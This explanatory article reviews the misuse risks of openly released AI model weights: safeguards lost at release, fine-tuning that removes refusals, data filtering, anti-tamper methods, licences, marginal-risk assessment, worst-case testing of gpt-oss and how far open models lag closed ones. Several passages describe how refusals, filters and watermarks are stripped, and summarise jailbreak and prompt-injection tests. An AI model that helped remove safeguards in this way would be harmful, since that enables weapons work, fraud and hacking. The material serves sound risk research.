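# Security risks of openly released generative models: misuse in biotechnology, health care and politics

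## What is an open release, and what does it give up?

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Anyone can then download the model, alter it and run it without asking the developer. Meta, Amazon and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published models this way, and researchers and businesses around the world build on them. People who want a model for fraud, propaganda or weapons work can download the same files, and the developer cannot take them back. Since 2019, developers, researchers and governments have argued over how much danger this adds and which models, if any, should stay on a company's own servers.

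### Models, weights and fine-tuning

A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large body of data and produces new data that follow them. Language models, the kind behind chatbots, produce text and computer code. Other models produce images, video or imitations of a person's voice. Biological design models learn from protein or genome sequences and propose new ones.

All of them work by arithmetic on a very large set of weights, which are close to random at the start of training. The training software feeds the model an example, measures how far the output falls from the real data, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. What the model learns about grammar or chemistry is spread across those numbers, and nobody can read it line by line as a programmer reads source code, but people can copy the numbers without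 understanding them.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, to change what it does. It costs little compared with the original training because it starts from a model that someone has already paid to develop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). People use fine-tuning to adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking. Developers also use it to train a nearly finished model to refuse harmful requests. Open weights worry security researchers because further training can also remove those refusals.

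### The range of release options

A developer can keep a model in-house, let anyone copy it, or choose one of several options in between. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access. The table below merges some of them and adds gated download, in which the developer gives the weights only to approved users.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
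| Internal use | Nothing | Everything |
| Hosted access, through an app or a programming interface | Send requests and receive outputs | Weights, filters, logs and accounts |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train their own variant on the developer's service | Weights, servers and accounts |
| Gated download | Run and alter the model, once approved | The choice of who gets a first copy |
| Public weights | Run, alter and pass on the model, without approval | Licence terms |
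| Fully open source | All of that, and also study or repeat the training | Almost nothing |

Developers lose the most control when someone first downloads the model, whether or not the release is gated. An approved user who passes the files on turns a gated release into a public one. The closed levels of release are not fully secure either. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customers have been able to override a hosted model's safeguards through the developer's own fine-tuning service.

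In everyday speech, "open source" covers both of the last two rows of the table, but Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term for releases that include the training data and code along with the weights, such as the OLMo models of the research institute Ai2. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi are open-weight only. Full openness is rare. Analysts for Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for.

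The missing data are a serious problem for science because nobody can repeat the training without them. They matter much less for misuse, since a person who wants to run a model or train it further needs the weights, and also having the details of the original training makes little difference. If anything, the missing data hinder auditors, who cannot check what hazardous material went into training.

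Licences do not fully prevent misuse either. Some allow nearly any use, while others set conditions. According to Lambert, companies that sell access to Kimi K3 need a separate agreement above a revenue threshold of 20 million dollars, and Meta attaches an acceptable-use policy to its models. Much of this has never come before a court. A licence may well restrain a firm with lawyers and a reputation, but it seems unlikely to restrain someone who already intends to commit a crime.

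### What the developer loses

When someone asks a closed chatbot for help with a crime, the request goes to a server that the developer runs. A filter may block the request before it reaches the model, the model may refuse, and a second filter may block the answer. The exchange also leaves a record tied to an account, which the developer can close. Of these safeguards, only the model's training to refuse is in the weights, so a person who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the rest.

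The first loss is monitoring. Tse and colleagues note that once a model is published, its developers can no longer watch how people use it, spot patterns of abuse or trace an incident back to its source. Much of what the public knows about the misuse of closed models comes from companies reading their own logs, but a copy on a private machine leaves no company log. A lack of reported misuse is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

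Without user accounts, the developer can no longer ban people or limit their use of the model. It can still publish a filter program with the weights. Tse and colleagues consider this worth doing because it prevents accidents and deters unsophisticated users, but they add that anyone with the weights can easily switch the filter off. Similarly, a hosting company can add hidden marks to everything its model produces to identify the text or images as machine-made, but someone running a local copy can leave them out.

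After an open release, a developer can no longer fix a flaw for every user. The developer of a closed model can repair it on its own servers, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. Bengio and colleagues explain that products built on the old weights meanwhile inherit the flaw. Users can also create new flaws accidentally. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's refusals.

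Last, developers cannot recall a model once they have released it openly. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete it, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier for casual malicious users. But a motivated person can still find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere.

Only the model-level safeguards remain. These are trained into the weights, and how long they last depends on how hard someone tries to remove them.

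### Why release is irreversible

A developer that keeps a model closed can still release it later, but publishing the weights cannot be undone. According to Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026), Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by the 27th. The company could still have kept the weights private until it released them on the 27th, a date confirmed in Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

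The asymmetry matters because nobody knows everything about a model on the day of its release. If two companies discover, three months after launch, that their models give real help with something dangerous, the one with a closed model can add a filter that evening or withdraw the model. The one that has published its weights can warn people and ask hosting sites to delete their copies, but the dangerous version stays in circulation. Opening a model too late loses the benefits of some months of open use, whereas opening it too early may do harm that nobody can undo. Other things being equal, that is an argument for waiting when the tests leave real doubt.

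Delaying a release often deprives researchers and small firms of weights they would have used, and it gives little protection if a rival has already published an equally capable model. Keeping weights closed also works only as long as nobody steals them. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but they also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

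### Who can make use of the weights

How much the lost controls matter depends on who downloads the files. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, so one of the two organisations has a direct stake in open release. They distinguish four kinds of actor:

- Ordinary users run the model as it comes. They do not change the weights, and they rely on tricks and tools that other people have already published.
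- Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model with public software and a single multi-processor machine.
- Professional teams have the engineers to retrain a model fully and to build it into a larger system that carries out long tasks.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power on the scale of an AI developer.

A company that hosts a model can try to tell these people apart and refuse access to some of them, but publishing the weights makes the model available to all of them at once.

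Tse and colleagues argue that a few skilled people can make a model dangerous in the hands of the many users who could never remove its safeguards themselves. One competent team can strip the safeguards and post the altered copy, and from then on an ordinary user needs only to download it. We therefore can't judge how many people will end up with an altered model from how many are able to alter it. A single team that is both able and willing to publish may be enough. Under the framework, a capability should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a closed one.

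That reasoning seems sound about what can happen, but Tse and colleagues don't estimate how often it does. A further complication is that a group with the resources of an AI developer, which is best placed to adapt a leading model for harm, is also the most able to build or buy something comparable instead.

### The cost of running a very large model

A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. The Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026) calculated the cost of running Kimi K3 in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters (essentially the weights) take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, but Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it. These cost about 17 million yuan, well over two million US dollars, and draw close to 45 kilowatts at full load, far more than a household supply can provide. K3 uses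 only 16 of its 896 sub-networks, or "experts", at each step, but the machine has to hold all 896 in fast memory because any of them may be needed next.

Tse and colleagues accept this as a real barrier, and they see the risk of deliberate adaptation of the largest open-weight models as concentrated among well-resourced actors. A person without such a machine can rent one or pay a company that hosts the model. Either way, the user is again going through a business, which can check identities and watch for abuse if it chooses to.

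The barrier is lower for models that are less capable than the best. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model of 816 billion parameters that runs on Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Amazon (2026) measured 56.6% for Muse Spark Open and 77.9% for the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. But many harmful tasks do not need the best model, so people can attempt them without paying for a data centre.

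### From GPT-2 to the open models of 2026

The argument over open release began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in plausible prose. The model was tiny by today's standards, but OpenAI declined to publish the full version because of the risk of malicious use. It worried, among other things, about spam and fake reviews in volumes that no filter could catch. It published a small version first and then larger ones over the following nine months, watching for abuse between releases. This was an early staged release, in which a developer opens access gradually with checks along the way.

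Opinion split at once. Critics, among them the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar, saw no evidence that GPT-2 could do the damage OpenAI described. Others set about rebuilding it from the published description. One copy, which cost about 50,000 dollars in computing, appeared in August 2019, before OpenAI had released the full model. When OpenAI did so, on 5 November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean either that caution had worked or that there had never been much to fear. The August copy showed that withholding weights delays access only until competitors catch up.

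GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published on 4 November 2026, has roughly 1,800 times as many. It was the leading open-weight model in early December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives it 337 points on an index that combines many tests, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model publicly available at the time. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, led the American open-weight models with 323. Other prominent open-weight models of late 2026 include Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral.

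## Which safeguards last once the weights are public?

System-level safeguards, such as filters and account bans, stop working once the weights are public, and training a model to refuse harmful requests works only until someone alters the weights. Data filtering, which leaves hazardous material out of training so that the model never learns it, has lasted longest in tests. But a user can still supply the missing information, and filtering has had mixed results on larger models.

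### Refusals in an unaltered model

Refusal training comes late in a model's development, so it changes how the model responds to a harmful request but leaves most of its knowledge of the subject in place. Many people have removed the refusals from published weights.

Refusals still matter for users who run a model without modifying it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, measured refusals in Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The testers downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers, as any well-equipped user could.

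CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and the model refused most of them. It also refused most when the testers used jailbreaks, wordings meant to trick a model into complying, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten longer tasks in which it had to build a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. Security professionals do the same kind of work to test their own systems, so a request for it need not sound malicious. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with attacks when a request is not openly hostile.

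GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The American models also ran with their companies' filters on, whereas GLM-5.2 had only the safeguards Z.ai had trained into its weights. The comparison therefore fairly reflects what users of each model would encounter, but it doesn't show whether Z.ai trained its model less carefully.

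CAISI warns that all these results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The testers used only prompts and did not try a version without refusals. A good score on such a test is therefore evidence about casual users, but very little evidence about determined ones.

CAISI also tested whether attackers could take control of GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in email or documents it was working through for a user. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. The model also resisted CAISI's specially developed attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the closed American models. Publishing the weights does less to undermine this safeguard because users would want to keep a protection that works in their favor.

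### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, have tried to measure how much harmful assistance refusals prevent. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), they define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards. They use this term to mean the ability to give accurate, usable instructions in reply to harmful requests.

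No public test measures this directly, and publishing one would be risky because it would contain dangerous questions and expert answers. The team therefore estimated it by multiplying the share of dangerous requests that a model complied with by its accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of harmless multiple-choice questions on related biology, chemistry and computer security. The resulting score is between 0 and 1.

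The team tested ten models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, but without safeguards, compliance rose to as much as 95%.

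A hypothetical example shows why the gap grows with model size. Suppose that a small model and a large one both comply with 4% of dangerous requests as released and 95% without safeguards. At 55% accuracy, the small model's score rises from 0.02 to 0.52. At 85% accuracy, the large model's rises from 0.03 to 0.81. The two models look almost equally safe until their refusals are removed. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in both families. The pattern is a strong argument for worst-case testing, in which a skilled team tries to adapt a model for harm before the developer publishes it.

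The score is a rough measure. A model that can answer harmless questions may still be unable to guide someone through a dangerous project, and it can gain points on multiple-choice tests by guessing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. The smallest Llama model's 55% may therefore reflect little real knowledge, in which case the true gap probably grows faster with size than it does in the published figures. Dombrowski and colleagues also studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

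### Leaving hazardous knowledge out

If a refusal only hides a model's dangerous knowledge, a developer might do better never to teach the model that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, tested this by training language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). The team trained one model on the full dataset and the others after removing documents that might teach biology relevant to weapons.

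Their full filter has two steps. A simple program looks for technical terms from a prepared list and passes any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the total. A small language model then decides which of the rest to drop. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. For the main phase of training, the team preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so it skipped the second step and dropped every document the word list had caught. That removed about 8.4% of the documents, including a good deal of harmless science.

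The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the biology test in which they could not compare the possible answers. They scored about the same as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text on the excluded subject, in 10,000 steps, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with other safeguards, which in earlier research had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Harmless further training did not restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid the rival safeguard that the team had trained into a finished model. This matters for open-weight models because so many honest users fine-tune them.

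These are impressive results for small models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 400 times as many parameters, and nobody knows whether a larger model, which can learn more from a few stray documents, needs a much stricter filter. The attempt to restore the knowledge took only about 17 hours on two specialised processors, and a professional team could use far more computing time. The experiment shows that filtering makes tampering much harder, but not how much tampering a filtered model can withstand.

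### What a filtered model can still do

The main weakness of filtering is that a user can supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. Both filtered and unfiltered models then answered well. A model connected to a search engine could find such text without anyone pasting it in.

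O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little when a search tool can find the information, because a person can use that tool directly. That seems right for single facts. It is less convincing for a capable model that can explain a difficult paper to a beginner or combine several papers, since understanding the material may be harder than finding it.

A second safeguard, circuit breaking, also helped. It trains a model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous subjects. Models with this protection did badly on the questions even when the supplied text contained the answer, and models with both filtering and circuit breaking held up best overall. But no combination of safeguards worked when the team both retrained the model and supplied the text. Teaching the models false information about the subject gave no clear benefit over filtering. It often even raised their scores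 on the biology test, perhaps because it made them more familiar with the style of the questions.

Filtering has not worked in every case. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite research in which one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The reason is hard to determine because developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how they chose it. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that removing a whole scientific field can give lasting protection, while removing a narrow topic does not. Filtering also does little against simpler tendencies such as abusive language, because a model can pick up insults almost anywhere, whereas it needs detailed knowledge to help with laboratory work.

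### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders use the same skills. In October 2026 Moonshot AI tried filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model close to the best in the world. During development, the company saw the model's ability to exploit software flaws rise steadily. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

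It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. To pass, a model had to make the target run code the model chose, within three attempts. The table combines the results for Kimi with two further scores from Moonshot's test, which Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

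| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over K3. Timing may partly explain this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with a great deal of additional training, so the company was limiting what an existing model would learn next, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. The other likely reason is that finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding of code as repairing one, and Moonshot wanted to sell a model that programs well.

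According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026), Moonshot's stated aim is to avoid open releases that advance the overall frontier of hacking ability. This is a narrower aim than making the model harmless. The company also argues that open models help defenders, for example by letting more organisations inspect old software that gets little attention. Maier adds that Moonshot places the released model behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

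*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AISI, reports that Kimi matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks. Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach that level, though neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot may well have kept its promise about the frontier, but it still published a very capable hacking model. The two Kimi scores do not measure how much further training someone would need to recover the lost 9.5 points.

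### Training against tampering

Filtering has to happen before or during training, which is expensive to repeat, so many researchers have looked for ways to protect a finished model. Some use unlearning, which trains the model to lose particular knowledge. Others try to shape the weights so that later changes have less effect.

So far these methods have mostly failed against people who try to undo them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that a small amount of further training can reverse unlearning. They judged data filtering more robust, but called technical protections for open-weight models immature overall. Some methods also damage the model. O'Brien and colleagues left one well-known technique out of their comparison partly because in earlier tests it made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks, and still resisted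 retraining poorly.

Casper and colleagues think that someone with enough data and further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make this burdensome. Safeguards can be useful without making tampering impossible. If restoring a dangerous ability took as much effort as building it some other way, the published weights would save an attacker no effort.

It is difficult to know whether an open-weight model's safeguards will resist tampering, because researchers can only test the attacks that they think of and can afford. A stronger attack discovered a year after release would work on every existing copy. The safeguards therefore have to hold against future methods as well as present ones, and no published experiment can establish that they will.

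A developer might instead keep the dangerous knowledge separate. For closed models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest training the main model on filtered data, putting the sensitive knowledge in a database, and connecting the two only for trusted users. With an open-weight model, the developer could publish the filtered model and keep the database private. A developer could also train a model so that hazardous knowledge collects in one removable part of the weights, then remove that part from the published copy. Vetted scientists could then use the complete model while everyone else had the reduced one.

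These designs are attractive in biology, where the withheld knowledge also serves vaccine research. But they depend on separating that knowledge cleanly from the rest of the model, which developers have not yet been shown to be able to do in a leading model. If traces of it remain in the published part, further training might restore the rest. Even with a perfect separation, outsiders could supply their own documents in place of the withheld ones, a weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found in filtered models.

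### Hosting sites and altered copies

Other measures try to control how copies spread. Hosting sites can refuse to carry a model, but they have many to police. *Open Technical Problems* reports that people have trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. This figure doesn't measure downloads or harmful uses. Several of the models may be versions of the same original, and some people want a model without refusals for harmless reasons, such as writing crime fiction.

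Altering a model is normal, so hosting sites can't simply treat it as a warning sign. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the largest of these sites, and found that 21% went to fine-tuned models and another 16% to models that someone had trained further on general data. A reviewer would have to work out what each change was for.

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023. One imitated Xi's singing voice. Staff justified removing it by noting that its maker had used a component whose licence prohibited use for political purposes. The component developer's restriction therefore applied in practice to a model that someone else had built, but only because Hugging Face chose to enforce it.

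### Do licence terms carry over?

Many popular licences contain no use restrictions to enforce. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found ordinary open-source licences on 61.5% of the models on Hugging Face. Only 12.1% had a Responsible AI Licence, which forbids listed harmful uses. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that models whose licences include a use policy have been gaining a larger share of downloads.

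A developer's list of forbidden uses may conflict with an open-source licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examines Apache 2.0, one of the most common open-source licences. The licence grants such broad rights, without conditions on use, that it leaves no legal room to restrict models derived from the original.

Use restrictions often disappear as people build on a model. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) traced 908,449 models with a known parent or descendant and found a compliance risk or conflicting licence label in 55.46% of them. One model based on Meta's Llama 3, for example, carried an Apache 2.0 label, which does not include Meta's use policy. Among models derived from Google's Gemma family or from models with non-standard licences, half lost their licence information at the first step. Most of this is probably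 carelessness, and the total includes problems unrelated to misuse. Even so, someone who downloads a model three steps from the original may never learn that the original developer prohibited certain uses.

*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and advises rights holders to add contracts or gated access if they need later users to comply. Those measures give the original developer someone to hold responsible, but people can no longer start work without asking, which is part of the appeal of an open release.

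### Provenance marks

Provenance marks, such as hidden marks in generated text and images, are meant to help trace a model or its output. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues found that fairly simple processing can remove or degrade such marks and that people can forge them. A forged mark could make a real photograph look machine-made, which is a particular concern for labels on campaign material.

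Researchers are developing ways to identify which original model an altered copy came from, which Casper and colleagues list among the field's open problems. These methods could help investigators trace how a dangerous version spread and help developers learn what people do with their releases, but they would not stop anyone from running the copy.

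## How is the added risk of an open release measured?

Determined users can remove a published model's safeguards, so its developer needs to know what the model would let them do that they could not do already. This added danger is called marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models and older technologies such as web search. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds very little risk if an encyclopedia explains it just as well.

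### Six steps, applied to voice-cloning fraud

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from computer security, where specialists work through possible attacks before they happen. Suppose that a developer wants to publish a model that imitates a person's voice from a short recording. It worries that criminals will phone parents in their child's voice and beg for money. The six steps would go roughly as follows:

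1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone swindler with a laptop is a different problem from a criminal call centre that employs programmers.
2. Establish the existing risk. Swindlers pretended to be relatives in trouble long before voice cloning, so the analyst needs to know how much they steal without the new model.
3. Examine the existing defences. Banks query unusual transfers, and a suspicious parent can hang up and ring the child.
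4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The analyst asks whether criminals could defraud more people with this model than by acting, using a closed voice service or downloading an older open model.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the extra risk. Families might agree on a password, or banks might hold large payments for a day.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. An estimate might assume that swindlers lack only a convincing voice, when their real difficulty is moving the money unnoticed.

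The result of step four depends heavily on the point of comparison. In a hypothetical example, there are 100 successful frauds a year without any AI, 200 with the tools available today and 210 if the developer publishes its model. The new total is 110 higher than without AI, but the release itself adds only 10 frauds, or 5%. The developer could also compare an open release with a closed release of the same model. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming the closed version would be safe, because people can get around a company's filters too.

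The first step is to define the imagined attacker, but Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that tests of AI misuse routinely leave this attacker vague. Zhang proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. Without such a description, two teams can reach opposite conclusions about the same model because one had a student in mind and the other a state laboratory.

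### Gaps in the early evidence

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against the six steps and found that only one, on computer-generated child abuse images, covered them all. The studies of phishing emails, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons gave no evidence of marginal risk, while those of voice cloning and sexual deepfakes gave some. The voice-cloning study, from 2019, was clear about the criminals and its own assumptions but did little to compare open models directly with the alternatives.

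As Kapoor and colleagues point out, an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. But it can't establish on its own whether openness makes people less safe. Their co-authors included staff of Meta and Hugging Face, which have an interest in open models and benefit from a high standard of proof for harm. The standard still seems fair for judging any claim of added danger. However, the survey dates from early 2024, and its findings about weak evidence concern much less capable models than those of 2026.

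The method's designers acknowledge that it does not weigh the risks of a release against the benefits, or count what people lose if the developer keeps the model closed. They also acknowledge that it cannot cover a kind of misuse that nobody has thought of.

### Worst-case testing of gpt-oss

Because attackers can alter an open model's weights, OpenAI published a worst-case test of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two new open-weight models, in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether attackers could train the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In OpenAI's risk framework, a model with High capability in biology could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

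In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They gave gpt-oss further training in each field and compared it with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what someone might get from it by tricking it.

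The team ran four biology tests of its own. In one, the models had to diagnose errors in 52 laboratory procedures that experts had used and that were not available online. Twelve biologists with doctorates answered the same questions to set a human standard. The adapted gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical know-how and scored lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the adapted model did about as well as o3 on these, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528.

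On a test that asked for long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the adapted model beat the experts' score of about 20%. The adapted model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had specifically tried to improve that skill.

In cybersecurity, further training made little difference. The team tested the models on puzzles from hacking competitions and five simulated computer networks. Scores on the professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss did worse than o3. No model, including o3, completed any network without hints. Many of the failures came from wasting time, struggling with tools or dropping a promising approach too early, and had little to do with hacking itself. Wallace and colleagues estimated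 that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws might accept that, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI concluded that the adapted model did not reach the High level in either field. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, without significantly advancing the frontier. The results contributed to the company's decision to publish the weights.

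The comparison with other open models probably exaggerates how much risk gpt-oss added, because the team did not adapt those models in the same way. But the test may underestimate what a better-prepared attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools fairly simple. They also measured a model's contribution to risk only by its test scores, whereas criminals may care more about how easy the model is to run or how often it makes things up.

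OpenAI was judging its own product, although outside groups commented on the work. The study found that gpt-oss resembled o3, an older model that fell below OpenAI's High level for biology. By August 2025 the company was already treating a newer closed system, ChatGPT Agent, as High. The finding offers no reassurance about the far more capable open models that companies have published since.

### Tests designed for closed models

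In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They looked for four practices suited to the particular risks of open weights. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none.

Tse and colleagues say that existing evaluations largely assume a closed release. The developer of a closed model can test it much as customers will use it, with the filters running, and test it again after each change. An open model has no single final form because outsiders can alter it. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the range of altered versions that outsiders could produce, which requires full access to the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for analyzing the harm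 a model could do after malicious further training.

Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations do not systematically compare a new model with existing tools and closed models, so even an alarming worst-case score may be of little use for estimating added risk. As of August 2026, Casper and colleagues still considered it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

### How far open models trail closed ones

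Capability lag is a rougher but more widely available measure. It is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. If a closed model gains a dangerous skill in January and the lag is four months, defenders have until about May to prepare for people using that skill without the company's safeguards.

In July 2026 AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It estimated that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and matched each open model to the earlier closed model with the most similar results. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

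The longer figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI regards this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks to test models on. AISI also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

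The lag depends on the subject as well as the model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking, a lag of four months, but its overall abilities were closer to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. On one set of mathematics problems it scored 98.6%, slightly above the 97.1% of Anthropic's newer Opus 4.8. On a private test of translating programs between programming languages, it scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8.

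The measured lag of open models also seems to depend on whether a test is public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 tests and finds that open models trail the frontier by 4 to 6 months on public tests, but by 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. A likely reason is that developers can tune their models to public tests, or that the questions end up in the training data. If so, results on public tests understate how far behind open models are.

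Averaged over many abilities, open models have stayed within a few months of closed ones. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general capability index, compared with three in an earlier estimate. Mozilla found a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete. The narrowing gap that AISI measured in hacking therefore does not establish that open models are catching up in every ability.

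Raschka produced a newer estimate on 3 December 2026. For each open model, he counted the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high to the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. A month later it was still the best open model, but the closed score it had matched was a month older, so it was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at its release. Raschka counted only closed models that the public could use, so their developers may have reached the same scores privately earlier.

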